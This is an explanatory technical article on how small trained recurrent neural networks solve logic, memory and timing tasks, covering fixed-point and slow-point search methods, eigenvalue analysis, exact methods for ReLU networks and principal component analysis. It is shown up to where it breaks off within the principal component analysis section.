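# How small trained recurrent networks compute logic, memory and timing: fixed points, oscillations and what they reveal

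## Recurrent networks, their training tasks and the language of dynamics

A recurrent neural network is an artificial network whose units feed back on one another, so its activity at each moment depends on the current input and on its activity a moment earlier. This feedback gives the network a memory and suits it to problems that unfold in time. Engineers have used recurrent networks to translate text and forecast time series. Neuroscientists use them as simplified models of brain circuits, mainly in the cortex, where recurrent connections are dense.

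Much of what researchers understand about these networks comes from small ones, with roughly 50 to 1,000 units, trained on tasks that can be stated in a sentence, such as switching the output on if both inputs pulsed or holding the last value until a new one arrives. Training such a network is routine, but explaining how it works is harder. A network with 50 units, two inputs and one output has 2,500 recurrent weights, 100 input weights and 50 output weights, and nobody can work out the mechanism just by reading those 2,650 numbers. Researchers usually treat the network as a dynamical system (a state, plus a rule for how the state changes) and look for states where it stops changing or nearly stops. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), gave this approach the form that most later work follows.

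### The network in continuous and in discrete time

The hidden state $h$ of a network with $N$ units is a list of $N$ numbers, one activity per unit. In continuous time it obeys

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \tanh(W h + W_{in}\, x), \qquad z = W_{out}\, h .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of recurrent weights, and $W_{in}$ is the matrix of weights from the input to the units. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1; it is nearly linear around zero and nearly flat far from it. The term $-h$ makes every activity decay towards zero at a rate set by the time constant $\tau$, and the tanh term counteracts this decay. The readout $z$ is a weighted sum of the activities and has no dynamics of its own, so all of the network's memory and computation over time must rely on $h$.

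A computer advances this equation in steps. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, multiplies the present rate of change by a step length $\delta t$ and adds the result to the present state:

$$h(t+\delta t) = (1-\alpha)\, h(t) + \alpha \tanh\big(W h(t) + W_{in}\, x(t)\big), \qquad \alpha = \delta t/\tau .$$

When the step equals the time constant, $\alpha$ is 1, the old state drops out of the first term, and what remains is

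$$h(t+1) = \tanh\big(W h(t) + W_{in}\, x(t)\big).$$

Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, derive the update this way, with $\tau = 1$ and a step of one millisecond. The same update is the basic recurrent layer in standard machine-learning software. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the same derivation. The version with $\alpha$ below 1 is called the "leaky" network.

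Euler's method is accurate when the step is short compared with $\tau$. Here the step equals $\tau$, so the discrete network is best treated as a system in its own right. It is a map, which jumps from one state to the next, whereas the continuous equation defines a flow, which moves continuously through the states in between. Monfared and Durstewitz (2020), in *Transformation of ReLU-based recurrent neural networks from discrete-time to continuous-time*, point out that a map can behave chaotically with a single variable while a flow needs at least three, and that a nonlinear map in general has no corresponding flow that passes through the same states at the same times. In the discrete update, $h(t)$ appears only inside the tanh. With $W$ at zero, the state would depend on the latest input alone, so any memory that spans more than one step comes from the recurrent weights.

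### Training

Training starts from random weights and a large set of examples, each pairing an input series with its target output series. Jarne and Laje used at least 15,000 examples per task and added noise at 10% of the pulse height. Training aims to reduce the squared difference between output and target, summed over outputs and time steps: $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \sum_j |z_j(t) - z_j^{target}(t)|^2$. Backpropagation through time treats successive time steps as layers of one deep network with shared weights, and works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. An optimiser such as Adam then adjusts all the weights slightly. The backward calculation multiplies one matrix per time step, so its result tends to vanish or explode over long delays. Some of the earliest studies instead used FORCE learning, which *Transferring Learning from External to Internal Weights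 in Echo-State Networks* describes as very fast weight changes combined with strong feedback. Sussillo and Barak trained their flip-flop this way. They changed only the output weights, but because the output fed back into the network, those changes also altered its recurrent dynamics. Under either method, the error depends only on the output. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) point out in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that the optimisation specifies what the network should produce but not how it should do so.

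### The tasks

The logic gates take two inputs, each of which may or may not carry a pulse. In Jarne and Laje's version, each pulse lasts 20 ms, and the two pulses coincide if both occur. The output must switch to high or stay low 20 ms after they end.

| Pulse on input 1 | Pulse on input 2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | low | low | low |
| no | yes | low | high | high |
| yes | no | low | high | high |
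| yes | yes | high | high | low |

NOT has one input, and its output is high when the input is low and low when the input is high. The two-input gates are static functions for an ordinary feedforward network. When the inputs are pulses, the gates are also memory tasks, because the inputs have returned to zero by the time the network has to produce its output.

A flip-flop is a one-bit memory. The set-reset kind has two input lines, and its output depends on which of them pulsed last:

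| Set pulse | Reset pulse | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | stays as it was |
| no | yes | goes low |
| yes | no | goes high |
| yes | yes | (excluded from the training data) |

A second set pulse in a row changes nothing. Other studies use one input line per bit, with a positive pulse for set and a negative pulse for reset. The 3-bit flip-flop of Sussillo and Barak has three such lines and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, with pulses of +1 or −1 at random moments. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line, regardless of pulses on the other two. The network therefore needs $2^3 = 8$ distinct memory states. Studies also differ in timing. In *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks* (Jarne, 2021), the target changes 20 ms after the pulse. In the one-bit task of *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), errors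 count only in a window that opens after a delay, so the output is unconstrained during the delay.

Two tasks require the network to oscillate. In the sine-wave task, the input is a constant that stays on throughout, and the output should be a sine wave of amplitude 1 at a frequency set by the input's value. Sussillo and Barak used 51 frequencies, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so one cycle takes between about 10 and 63 units. In the other task, from Jarne and Laje, the input is a single pulse with no further input after it. The output should begin to oscillate at 30 Hz (a cycle of about 33 steps) 20 ms after the pulse, and should stay low if there was no pulse.

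In the delay task of Jarne and Laje, the network must output a copy of the input pulse 20 ms after the original, and zero otherwise. It therefore has to hold the pulse for twenty updates without further input. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network on a two-point moving average. Pulses with random heights between −1 and 1 arrive at random times, and after each one the network should output the mean height of the last two. This requires memory for two continuous quantities, whereas a flip-flop stores only signs.

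These tasks are computationally simple, and Sussillo and Barak describe theirs as intentionally so. They are useful because the correct behaviour is completely known. A 3-bit flip-flop has eight memories and 24 single-bit transitions, since any of the three bits can flip from each memory. A proposed mechanism has to account for all of them, and researchers can check each transition by sending the pulse and watching the network's response. No such list exists for a network that translates sentences. The same behaviour can still come from different mechanisms. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from networks that kept the eight memories at eight fixed points, then altered the weights until the fixed points disappeared, while preserving the behaviour.

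### The language of dynamics

*State space* is the space of all possible hidden states, with one axis per unit. For two tanh units it is a square with sides running from −1 to 1, and the network's activity at any moment is a point in that square. For 50 units it has 50 dimensions and can't be drawn, but the activity is still a single point. The *trajectory* is the path of that point over time, which is a continuous curve for a flow and a sequence of separate points for a map.

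A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input can illustrate most of the remaining terms. Its state follows $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t))$. If it starts at 0.10, its trajectory runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and then settles at about 0.96, because $\tanh(2 \times 0.96)$ is again about 0.96. A state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant is a *fixed point*. This unit has three fixed points, at about −0.96, 0 and +0.96. The outer two are *attractors*, since a state that starts near one of them returns to it. Zero is not an attractor, because the slightest push sends the state away from it. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting states that end there, like the land that drains into one lake. Here all positive starting states end at +0.96 and all negative ones at −0.96.

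The unit is already a crude one-bit memory. Suppose it rests at −0.96 and receives an input of +1 through a weight of 1. The state moves to −0.72, then −0.42, then +0.16. If the pulse ends after two steps, the state is still negative and returns to −0.96. If it lasts three steps, the state becomes positive and continues to +0.96 without further input.

Two such units with no connection between them have nine fixed points, because each unit has three. Four are attractors near the corners of a square, and one in the middle repels in every direction. The other four, near the midpoints of the sides, are *saddles*. At the saddle (0.96, 0), a nudge to the first unit dies away, while a nudge to the second grows until the state reaches one of the two corners on that side. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a walker coming down from the heights can end up in either valley.

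A *limit cycle* is an isolated closed orbit, and a stable one attracts nearby states. The standard example is a clock's pendulum, which the clockwork returns to its usual swing after a small push. A frictionless pendulum without clockwork also repeats its motion, but after a push it keeps the new, wider swing, so its orbits are not isolated and none of them attracts. In a map, the state moves around the cycle in discrete jumps and may never land on exactly the same point twice.

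A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in the dynamics. As the recurrent weight of the single unit falls from 2 to 1, the two attractors move towards zero and merge there; below 1 there is one fixed point and no memory. Inputs can also cause bifurcations. If a constant input to the original unit exceeds about 0.53, the negative attractor meets the watershed between the two attractors and both disappear. A pulse of +1 can therefore flip the memory, but a pulse of 0.5 cannot, however long it lasts. With an input just past the threshold, say 0.55, there is no fixed point on the negative side, but near −0.71 the state still moves by less than 0.01 per step. This is a *slow point*, and over a short enough task it functions like a fixed point.

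These terms apply to both maps and flows. Setting $h(t+1) = h(t)$ in the discrete update and setting $dh/dt = 0$ in the continuous equation both give $h = \tanh(Wh + W_{in}x)$, so the fixed points are identical, but their stability can differ. Caruso and Jarne (2023), in *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling*, note that a fixed point that is stable in the map is also stable in the flow, but that the converse does not always hold. With a recurrent weight of −2, for example, the flow settles at zero, while the map overshoots zero at every step and ends up alternating between +0.96 and −0.96. This oscillation is caused by the step length, and in the leaky version it disappears once the step is shorter than two thirds of the time constant. An oscillation in a discrete network therefore does not imply that a continuous network with the same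 weights would also oscillate.

Sussillo and Barak use a slightly different notation. They track the summed input to each unit before the tanh and write $\dot{x} = -x + J\tanh(x) + Bu$, where $J$ holds the recurrent weights and $u$ is the input. If $x^*$ is a fixed point of their equation, $\tanh(x^*)$ is a fixed point of the one above with the same weights, and results carry over between the two forms.

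### From 2013 to 2026

Before trained networks became common, theorists who wanted a network with a known mechanism mostly built the mechanism in by hand, as Hopfield did in 1982 for networks that store patterns. Sussillo and Barak instead trained a network of 1,000 units on the flip-flop, one of 200 on the sine wave and one of 100 on the moving average. They then searched numerically for fixed points and slow points, and asked whether these explained what training had produced. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network models, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) date the study of trained networks as dynamical systems from Sussillo and Barak's paper.

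The method and its test cases are still in use. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies the same kind of search to a tanh network that switches between two rhythms. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) use 2-bit and 3-bit flip-flops to test a way of shrinking a trained network while keeping its fixed points apart. The largest recent case is an image classifier with 4,096 neurons. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) froze this network's memory at each processing step so that there would be a fixed point to look for.

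## Finding fixed points and slow points

A fixed point solves $h = \tanh(Wh + W_{in}x)$. For a single unit, plotting both sides shows the solutions. A network of 50 units has 50 coupled nonlinear equations, with no general formula for the solutions and no way to know in advance how many there are. Fifty units, each connected only to itself with a weight of 2, would have $3^{50}$ fixed points, about $7 \times 10^{23}$, because each unit has three. Researchers therefore usually search numerically around the states the network visits during its task, rather than trying to find every fixed point.

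### The speed function and the search

Let $F(h)$ stand for the motion of the hidden state, meaning its rate of change in a flow or its jump over one step in a map. With $\tau = 1$ the formula is the same for both: $F(h) = -h + \tanh(Wh + W_{in}x)$. Sussillo and Barak define the speed function

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(h)|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(h)^2 ,$$

which they compare to the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so finding fixed points becomes a matter of finding the lowest places in a landscape, and ordinary optimisation software can do that. The procedure runs as follows:

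1. Hold the input constant.
2. Run the network on its task, record the hidden states and pick several hundred of them at random.
3. Starting from each one, adjust the state (not the weights) so that $q$ falls, until it stops falling.
4. Keep the end states where $q$ is below a threshold, and merge any that are practically identical.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and classify the point by its eigenvalues.

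In step 3, the state follows a different path from the one the network would take. For example, the speed of the single unit with a weight of 2 is greatest near 0.44, so $q$ has a hump there and a valley on each side. If the state starts at 0.10, the network moves it up to 0.96, whereas minimising $q$ moves it down to the fixed point at 0, which the network would never reach.

For the 3-bit flip-flop, Sussillo and Barak ran minimisations from 600 states along the transitions between memories and found 26 distinct fixed points. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 1,000 starting states, and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000.

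The optimiser needs the gradient of $q$, which is $J^{T}F$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$. Researchers used to derive $J$ by hand for each type of network. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) introduced a toolbox that computes $J$ by automatic differentiation, so the same code also handles gated networks such as LSTMs, whose update equations are much more complicated than a single tanh.

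The input chosen in step 1 determines which system the search examines. For the flip-flop and the moving average, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero, because the pulses are brief and they wanted to know what the network does between them. For the sine-wave network, they ran a separate search at each of the 51 input values, because each value defines different dynamics with its own fixed points. Some tasks have no natural resting input. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), the network steers an agent that never stays in one place, and the network receives its own last action as feedback. The analysis used the average of the four possible actions as input, which the network never receives during the task.

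### Why running the network misses saddles

The easiest way to find an attractor is to let the network run until it settles. To show what this leaves out, Sussillo and Barak use a flow with two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2 .$$

The first rate is zero when $x_2 = 0$ or $x_1 = \pm 1$, and the second when $x_2 = x_1/2$. Both are zero at three points: $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1/2)$ and $(-1, -1/2)$. The Jacobian collects the partial derivatives of the two rates:

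$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(\pm 1, \pm\tfrac12) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Linearisation replaces the true motion near a fixed point with $\dot{\delta} = J\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small displacement from the point. A displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ keeps its direction, and its length changes by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. At the origin the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \lambda - \tfrac12 = 0$, which gives 0.366 and −1.366. Over one unit of time, a displacement along $(1, 0.366)$ grows by 44% and one along $(1, -1.366)$ shrinks to about a quarter of its length, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two fixed points both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are attractors.

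A forward run ends at the origin only if it starts exactly on the curve of states that flow into it. If it misses this curve by 0.001 close to the origin, the error grows a thousandfold in about 19 units of time, and the state ends up at one of the attractors. Running time backwards finds repellers by turning them into attractors, but it doesn't help with saddles, because they remain saddles. At the origin, for example, the eigenvalues become −0.366 and 1.366, which still have opposite signs.

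Minimising $q$ avoids the problem because $q$ depends on the size of the motion and not on its direction. At a small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point, $F$ is approximately $J\delta$, so $q$ is approximately $\tfrac12|J\delta|^2$. If $J has no zero eigenvalue, this is positive for every nonzero $\delta$, so attractors, repellers and saddles are all local minima of $q$. Sussillo and Barak started several minimisations from trajectories that passed close to the suspected saddle, and two of the minimisations ended on it.

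### Reading the eigenvalues

The rules for flows and maps differ and are easy to mix up. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair describes a rotation in a plane.

| | Flow, $\lambda = a + ib$ | Map, $\mu = r e^{i\theta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a displacement | changes by $e^{at}$ in time $t$ | changes by $r^n$ in $n$ steps |
| Displacement dies away if | $a < 0$ | $r < 1$ |
| Displacement grows if | $a > 0$ | $r > 1$ |
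| Angular frequency | $b$ per unit of time | $\theta$ per step |
| Length of one cycle | $2\pi/\lvert b\rvert$ | $2\pi/\lvert\theta\rvert$ steps |

Suppose the map Jacobian at a fixed point has the eigenvalue pair $1.002 \pm 0.191i$. The modulus is 1.02, so a small displacement grows by 2% per step and doubles in 35 steps. The angle is 0.188 radians, so one turn takes about 33 steps, which is a frequency of about 30 Hz if a step lasts one millisecond. A negative real eigenvalue has an angle of $\pi$, so the displacement changes sign at every step. A real eigenvalue slightly below 1 means slow decay. At 0.99, a displacement takes about 100 steps to shrink to 37% of its size.

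For the tanh network, the map's Jacobian at a fixed point $h^*$ is $DW$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, $1 - (h_i^*)^2$. The flow's Jacobian (with $\tau = 1$) is $DW - I$, so each of its eigenvalues is the map's eigenvalue $\mu$ minus 1. The flow is stable if every $\mu$ has a real part below 1, while the map is stable only if every $\mu$ has a modulus below 1, which is stricter. The pair above becomes $0.002 \pm 0.191i$ in the flow. The frequency is almost the same, but the displacement takes about 350 units of time to double instead of 35.

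The slopes in $D$ are also why the eigenvalues of the weight matrix can't be used in place of the Jacobian's. The single unit's weight is always 2. At the fixed point 0, the slope is 1, so the map's eigenvalue is 2 and the point is strongly repelling. At the fixed point 0.96, the tanh is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.083, so the eigenvalue is 0.17 and the point is strongly attracting.

By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, linearisation gives the right qualitative picture near a fixed point if the point is *hyperbolic*, meaning that no eigenvalue lies on the border between growth and decay (a real part of 0 in a flow, a modulus of 1 in a map). At a non-hyperbolic point, the behaviour can depend on the nonlinear terms that linearisation leaves out. For example, a single tanh unit with a weight of exactly 1 has the eigenvalue 1 at zero, so any small state stays constant under the linearisation.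 But $\tanh(h) \approx h - h^3/3$, so the actual state decays slowly towards zero, taking about 450 steps to fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, say this could be a problem in theory but hasn't caused major trouble in practice. It is a real possibility, though, because anything that stores a continuous value needs eigenvalues close to the border, and even some flip-flops have them. When Smith and colleagues trained 100-unit gated networks on the 3-bit task with their own method, each of the eight memory states typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. It is hard to tell from the eigenvalues alone whether such a point holds a memory indefinitely or only for a long time.

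### Slow points and ghosts

A minimisation can also end where $q$ is not zero. The gradient $J^{T}F$ vanishes wherever $F = 0$, but it can also vanish where $F$ isn't zero, provided that $J$ has a zero eigenvalue. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with another flow in two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2 .$$

Fixed points need $x_1 = x_2$ and $(x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 = -a$. With $a = -0.3$ there are two of them, an attractor at about $(1.05, 1.05)$ and a saddle at about $(-0.05, -0.05)$. As $a$ rises to zero they approach each other and merge at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and for positive $a$ there is no fixed point. This is a *saddle-node bifurcation*. What remains is a *ghost*, a local minimum of $q$ at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac a2)$, where the state still moves with velocity $(-\tfrac a2, -\tfrac a2)$. The Jacobian at the ghost is

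$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 0, along $(1, 1)$, and −2, along $(1, -1)$. Sussillo and Barak give the second as $-\sqrt{2}$, but multiplying the matrix by $(1, -1)$ gives $(-2, 2)$, so −2 is correct. Either way, their qualitative description holds, and trajectories collapse quickly onto a common channel and then drift slowly along it. A network can use this drift to time a delay.

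At a slow point the linearised equation, $\dot{\delta} = J\delta + F$, keeps a constant term $F$. Sussillo and Barak treat the linear approximation as useful only where $J\delta$ is larger than both $F$ and the quadratic terms that linearisation drops. With $a = 0.3$, a displacement along $(1, -1)$ meets this condition if its length is between about 0.11 and 4, but a displacement along $(1, 1)$ never does, because $J\delta$ is zero in that direction. The linear approximation therefore describes the collapse onto the channel well, but movement along the channel depends on the constant and quadratic terms.

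Slow points are to be expected in trained networks because training examples have finite length. The training error therefore does not favour a true fixed point, where the state would never move, over a point where it moves slowly enough. For the same reason, letting a network settle completely can be misleading. The navigation study let its networks relax for a set number of steps, then tried to decode the agent's position from the hidden state. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, and the study concluded that longer relaxation leads to fixed points that are irrelevant to the task.

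### Two numbers on a sheet of slow points

Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network is an example of a trained network that computes with slow points. It has 100 units and two inputs. One input carries one-second pulses separated by 5 to 30 seconds. The other indicates when a pulse is present, so the network can register even pulses with a height near zero.

An engineer might store the last two pulse heights in a *plane attractor*, a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points with one coordinate for each height. Training produced an approximation of this, in which the points with $q$ below $10^{-4}$ formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 belonged to quickly decaying directions. A state pushed off the sheet therefore soon returns to it, but a displacement along the sheet persists, which lets the network remember the two heights.

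The search found only two fixed points on the sheet. One attracts along both directions of the sheet, and the second attracts along one direction and repels along the other. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, the states drifted in a pattern organised by these two points. A normal trial lasts about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that the two fixed points may also be ghosts, because their $q$ was around $10^{-21}$ and not exactly zero. At the corresponding speed, the state would take about 200 million units of time to move by 0.01, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

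When Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights and repeated the search, they found the sheet still roughly in place. However, $q$ had risen at all of its slow points, and the output drifted more. The mean squared error rose from about $10^{-7}$ but stayed below 0.01 on average. A search for only exact fixed points would have missed nearly all of this structure in both networks.

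### Thresholds and starting states

Whether a point counts as slow depends on the threshold for $q$, and published thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* accepts a fixed point when $q$ is below $10^{-10}$. *JEDI* (2026) uses $10^{-15}$ for a simulated memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex. For the single unit with an input of 0.55, just past the point where its negative attractor disappears, $q$ has a local minimum of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$. A threshold of $10^{-4}$ would include this minimum and a threshold of $10^{-8}$ would exclude it, although it functions like a memory state over a short trial.

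The numbers aren't directly comparable either. Some authors leave out the factor of ½. In a leaky network each step covers only a fraction $\alpha$ of the motion, so a $q$ computed from the change per step is smaller by $\alpha^2$, a factor of 100 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A more meaningful test is how far the state would drift during the task, which is roughly $T\sqrt{2q}$ over a time $T$. For a 30-unit wait this gives 0.4 at $q = 10^{-4}$ and 0.0004 at $q = 10^{-10}$. The study of high-rank scaffolds does something similar by requiring speeds orders of magnitude below those of normal operation. Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) did this for networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the results were similar each time. With a threshold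 of $10^{-8}$ it found about 500 approximate fixed points per network, spread along a curve. The curve is the main finding, since the count depends on the number of starts.

Starting states matter as much as thresholds. Each minimisation ends in a local minimum near its start, so the search will probably miss a fixed point far from all the starts. Taking the starts from the network's own trajectories keeps the search close to states that matter for the task, but it can still miss a saddle that would matter under other inputs if the sampled trajectories never pass near it. The rhythm-switching study used only six starts per rhythm, the average state and five slightly perturbed copies of it. This is a sensible way to look for a fixed point in the middle of an oscillation, but it gives almost no information about the rest of state space.

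As Smith and colleagues point out, the search is not guaranteed to succeed, and there is usually no independent count to check the result against. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025) derives the number and distribution of fixed points mathematically, but for a standard model of a chaotic network, not a trained one. A list of fixed points for a trained tanh network is therefore best treated as possibly incomplete.

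### Following a curve from one fixed point to the next

In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) trace a single curve instead of running many separate minimisations. They choose a direction $c$ and consider all the states where the motion points along $c$ or directly against it, so that $F(h) = \alpha c$ for some number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the leak). Because this gives $N$ equations for $N + 1$ unknowns, the solutions generally form a curve, called the *directional fiber*. Every fixed point lies on the fiber, with $\alpha = 0$. A tanh network with no input or bias always has a fixed point at the origin, so the tracing can start there and record each point where $\alpha$ returns to zero.

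In the two-variable system with the saddle at the origin, choosing $c = (1, 0)$ gives the condition $\dot{x}_2 = 0$, and the fiber is the straight line $x_2 = x_1/2$. Along it $\alpha = x_1(1 - x_1^2)/2$, which is zero at $x_1 = -1$, 0 and 1. One walk finds all three fixed points, and the saddle is no harder to find than the attractors. With $c = (0, 1)$, the fiber consists of the three lines $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$. A walk that leaves the origin along $x_2 = 0$ reaches a crossing, where it has no unique way to continue. The method therefore needs a direction $c$ whose fiber has no such crossings. If $W$ is also invertible, Katz and Reggia can compute a step length that provably keeps the walk on the right curve.

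They also replace the arbitrary threshold with a bound on rounding error, and reject a point only if its computed motion exceeds that bound. Two points count as duplicates if every coordinate differs by less than $2^{-21}$, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

The walk can miss fixed points, because a fiber can consist of several disconnected curves and the walk stays on one of them. On one 64-unit network, the walk found 694 fixed points that a baseline solver missed, and the baseline solver found 476 that the walk missed. The network therefore has at least 1,170 fixed points, and running both methods is better than relying on either one.

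### Exact solutions for piecewise-linear networks

Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, allow a different approach. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study maps of the form

$$z(t+1) = A\,z(t) + W \max(z(t), 0) + b ,$$

with a diagonal matrix $A$ and a constant vector $b$. Once it is clear which of the $M$ units are positive, the map is linear. The signs divide state space into $2^M$ regions, and each region has one candidate, $z^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1}b$, where $D$ now has a 1 on its diagonal for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. If the signs of $z^*$ match the region, the candidate is a true fixed point. If they don't, it is a *virtual* one and the network has no fixed point in that region.

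A single unit with the update $z(t+1) = 0.5z + 1.5\max(z, 0) - 1$ has two fixed points. For negative $z$, the candidate is −2, which is real because it is negative, and the slope of 0.5 makes it an attractor. For positive $z$, the candidate is +1, which is also real, and the slope of 2 makes it a repeller. If the constant is +1 instead of −1, the equation for negative $z$ gives +2 and the equation for positive $z$ gives −1. Both candidates have the wrong sign, so they are virtual and the unit has no fixed point.

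Checking every region is impractical for large networks, since 50 units already give about $10^{15}$ regions. SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points), an algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, starts in a random region and computes that region's candidate. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI moves to the region where it lies and repeats the process, restarting from a new random region after a set number of failures. It needs no threshold for $q$, locates both stable and unstable fixed points exactly, and also finds cycles, in which the state returns after $k$ steps. In tests on systems with one known fixed point, the number of regions SCYFI had to check depended on the system's eigenvalues, but in cases that Eisenmann and colleagues consider reasonable, that number grew no faster than polynomially with $M$.

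The proof that SCYFI's search takes at most linear time assumes conditions that include $\|A\| + \|W\| < 1$. Any network that satisfies this inequality brings every pair of states closer together at each step, so it has exactly one fixed point, an attractor, which running the network would find anyway. For networks with several memory states, the evidence for SCYFI's speed is empirical, and the paper calls the algorithm a heuristic. It will almost surely find a given fixed point if it runs for long enough, but there is no way to tell when it has found them all. SCYFI looks only for isolated fixed points and cycles, so it misses slow points and the whole line or plane of fixed points that a region may contain when $I - A - WD$ has no inverse.

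A search can be guaranteed to find every fixed point when the recurrent weight matrix has low rank. With rank $R$, the recurrent dynamics unfold in an $R$-dimensional subspace, and most of the linear regions lie entirely outside it. For 50 ReLUs and rank 2, each unit's threshold is a line across a plane, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) prove that solving one small linear system per piece finds all the fixed points. For $N$ units, the number of systems grows as $N^R$. In a rank-2 network that remembers an angle, they found 17 fixed points with this method, while SCYFI usually missed some of them when given the same number of matrix inversions. The advantage fades as the rank rises, because the number of pieces grows so quickly that 50 units could produce more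 than $10^{11}$ at rank 12.

Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend SCYFI to flows by changing the formula for the candidate. They tested it on networks trained to imitate the Lorenz system, a chaotic flow whose fixed points are known exactly, so the results can be checked directly. Saddles found this way can also be starting points for mapping basins of attraction. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace the set of states that flow into a saddle, which forms the boundary between neighbouring basins.

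None of these exact methods applies to tanh networks, which most of the studies of logic, memory and oscillation use. Smith and colleagues suggest avoiding the search by training a second network alongside the first. The second network takes any hidden state and returns a nearby fixed or slow point, and an extra term in the training error penalises motion at the points it returns. This also identifies which fixed point to use when linearising around a given state, which an ordinary list of fixed points doesn't do. But the extra term also influences the first network's dynamics, so the method can't be used to explain an already trained network.

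## Viewing population activity in principal components

Fixed points are the states where a network can rest. To see how the hidden state moves between them, researchers plot its trajectories. A network with 50 units has 50 axes, and a plot of any two will probably miss most of what happens. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the units' axes with new ones, ordered by how much the recorded activity varies along them, so researchers can plot just the first two or three. Jarne and Laje chose PCA for their networks because it was already widely used for both simulations and brain recordings.

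### The computation

The hidden states from every time step of every trial become the rows of one large matrix. For 100 trials of 200 steps and 50 units, it has 20,000 rows and 50 columns. Subtracting each column's mean centres the cloud of states on zero. The covariance matrix then records how the units vary together:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (h_m - \bar h)(h_m - \bar h)^{T} ,$$

where $M$ is the number of rows and $\bar h$ is the mean state. The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $C$, each of length 1, are the principal components. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$, and $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is that component's share of the total. A state's coordinate on the $k$-th axis of the plot is $v_k \cdot (h - \bar h)$.

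Take a network of three units that ends four kinds of trial in these states:

| Trial | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | −0.28 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.28 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.85 | −0.28 |

The means are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.32 & 0 \\ 0.32 & 0.40 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

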